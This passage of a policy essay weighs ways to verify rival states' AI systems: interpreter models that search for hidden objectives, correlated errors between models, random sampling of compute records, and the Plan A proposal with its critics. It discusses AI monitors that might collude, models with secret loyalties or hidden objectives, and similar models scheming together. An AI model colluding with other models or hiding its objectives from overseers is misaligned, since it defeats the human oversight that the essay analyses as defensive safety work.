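Few third states could build an interpreter good enough to help. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that only a small number of companies have the necessary computing power. A third state would probably have to adapt a model from one of the two rivals, and its interpreter might inherit that model's faults.

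### Errors that models share

Separately built interpreters can also make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often language models do this. Simply counting agreement would mislead, because two accurate models agree often by chance. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A simple similarity score is

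*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, *k* would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this score to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

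They also had nine AI judges mark other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge, for example, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as 67%. The experiments don't show how similar two interpreters' findings about a network would be, because they measured similarity with multiple-choice questions and used models that are old by late 2026 standards.

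Shared errors limit what extra interpreters can add. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a network is non-compliant. Three honest third-state interpreters each miss 30% of non-compliant networks and never accuse a compliant one. If all three clear the network, the judge's estimate falls to 0.7% if their errors are independent, but only to 7% if they always miss the same networks. Now suppose 10% of non-compliant networks have objectives that no existing interpreter can find, and the interpreters' other errors are independent. Three clearances then lower the estimate to 2.7%, and no number of further clearances could bring it below 2.4%.

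Similar models may share false alarms as well as blind spots, so a joint condemnation can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Goel and colleagues add that similarity could help AI agents scheme together. The commission could measure how similar the interpreters' errors are on its test networks and prefer pairs that fail in different ways. Such pairs would be less likely to share an error and might also have more trouble coordinating tacitly.

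### Checking computation instead of objectives

The two states could rely less on verdicts about objectives if they agreed on rules they can check in other ways. According to the United Nations brief, inspectors can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps copy the data passing between machines, and the system commits to a record that nobody can later change. Inspectors then pick records at random and examine them in a facility with no outside connection, for example by rerunning the computation. If 1% of the records were illicit, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, however large the data centre. A system like this could distinguish training from ordinary use and confirm that only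 approved models were running.

Two hostile states could accept such a finding because either can repeat the calculation without relying on an interpreter's argument. But an approved network with a hidden objective would pass every check.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario setting out its recommendation, Plan A. Under the plan, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries audit. *AI 2040* estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce runaway AI progress.

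The two countries would also open their research. Under the version that the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* favours, nearly all algorithms, code and experiments would become public at once. The weights, activations and some of the training data would stay inside the data centres, but anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on unfinished models.

This could help with several of the commission's problems. If both governments wanted a false verdict, an outside researcher could still bring contrary evidence. A developer would also struggle to train in a secret loyalty while American and Chinese monitors recorded and published each step. But the plan goes too far in treating this as practically the end of hidden loyalties. Some training data would remain hidden, and in Anthropic's stress test, data that passed screening could still make a model misaligned. Even a complete record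 of honest training wouldn't reveal an objective that arose by accident.

Plan A therefore confines AIs to secure data centres rather than depending on proof that they are aligned. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the confined AIs do and refer anything suspicious to people. These monitors would face the same temptation to collude as the commission's interpreters, but a missed objective would do less harm in a confined AI than in one the commission had cleared for release.

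In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator from METR says openness would make outside review much easier. For a recent risk report, METR had to justify its questions to AI companies in advance, and the companies could redact what it published. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. The evaluator admits that total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the United States' lead, and expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

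Openness has other drawbacks. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. It also warns that companies might avoid looking for misbehaviour if they couldn't keep the results private, which would leave a commission with less evidence. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter objects that researchers might publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware, so counting chips would no longer help. Another replies that if only the two governments knew the algorithm, each could secretly run it.

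Other critics doubt that the politics would work. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that an American president can't order all this alone, because private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money and courts protect property. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China may not expect to fall far enough behind to want such an intrusive agreement. It also warns that the monitoring would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. One of the plan's authors replied that the alternatives would be worse for privacy and that the plan could allow much more private use.

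The same essay's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones want to ban it, so the two presidents threaten each other until they reach a deal. The author replied that the team would welcome a better procedure, and that openness with hard bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

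Openness gives both sides the same facts, but someone still has to decide what they mean. More would be at stake in that decision than in the commission's hearings, because under Plan A each country could destroy much of the other's computing power if the deal broke down. The essay compares this threat with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Evidence that an AI has become dangerous would be more like the opinion of a panel of experts known for disagreeing.
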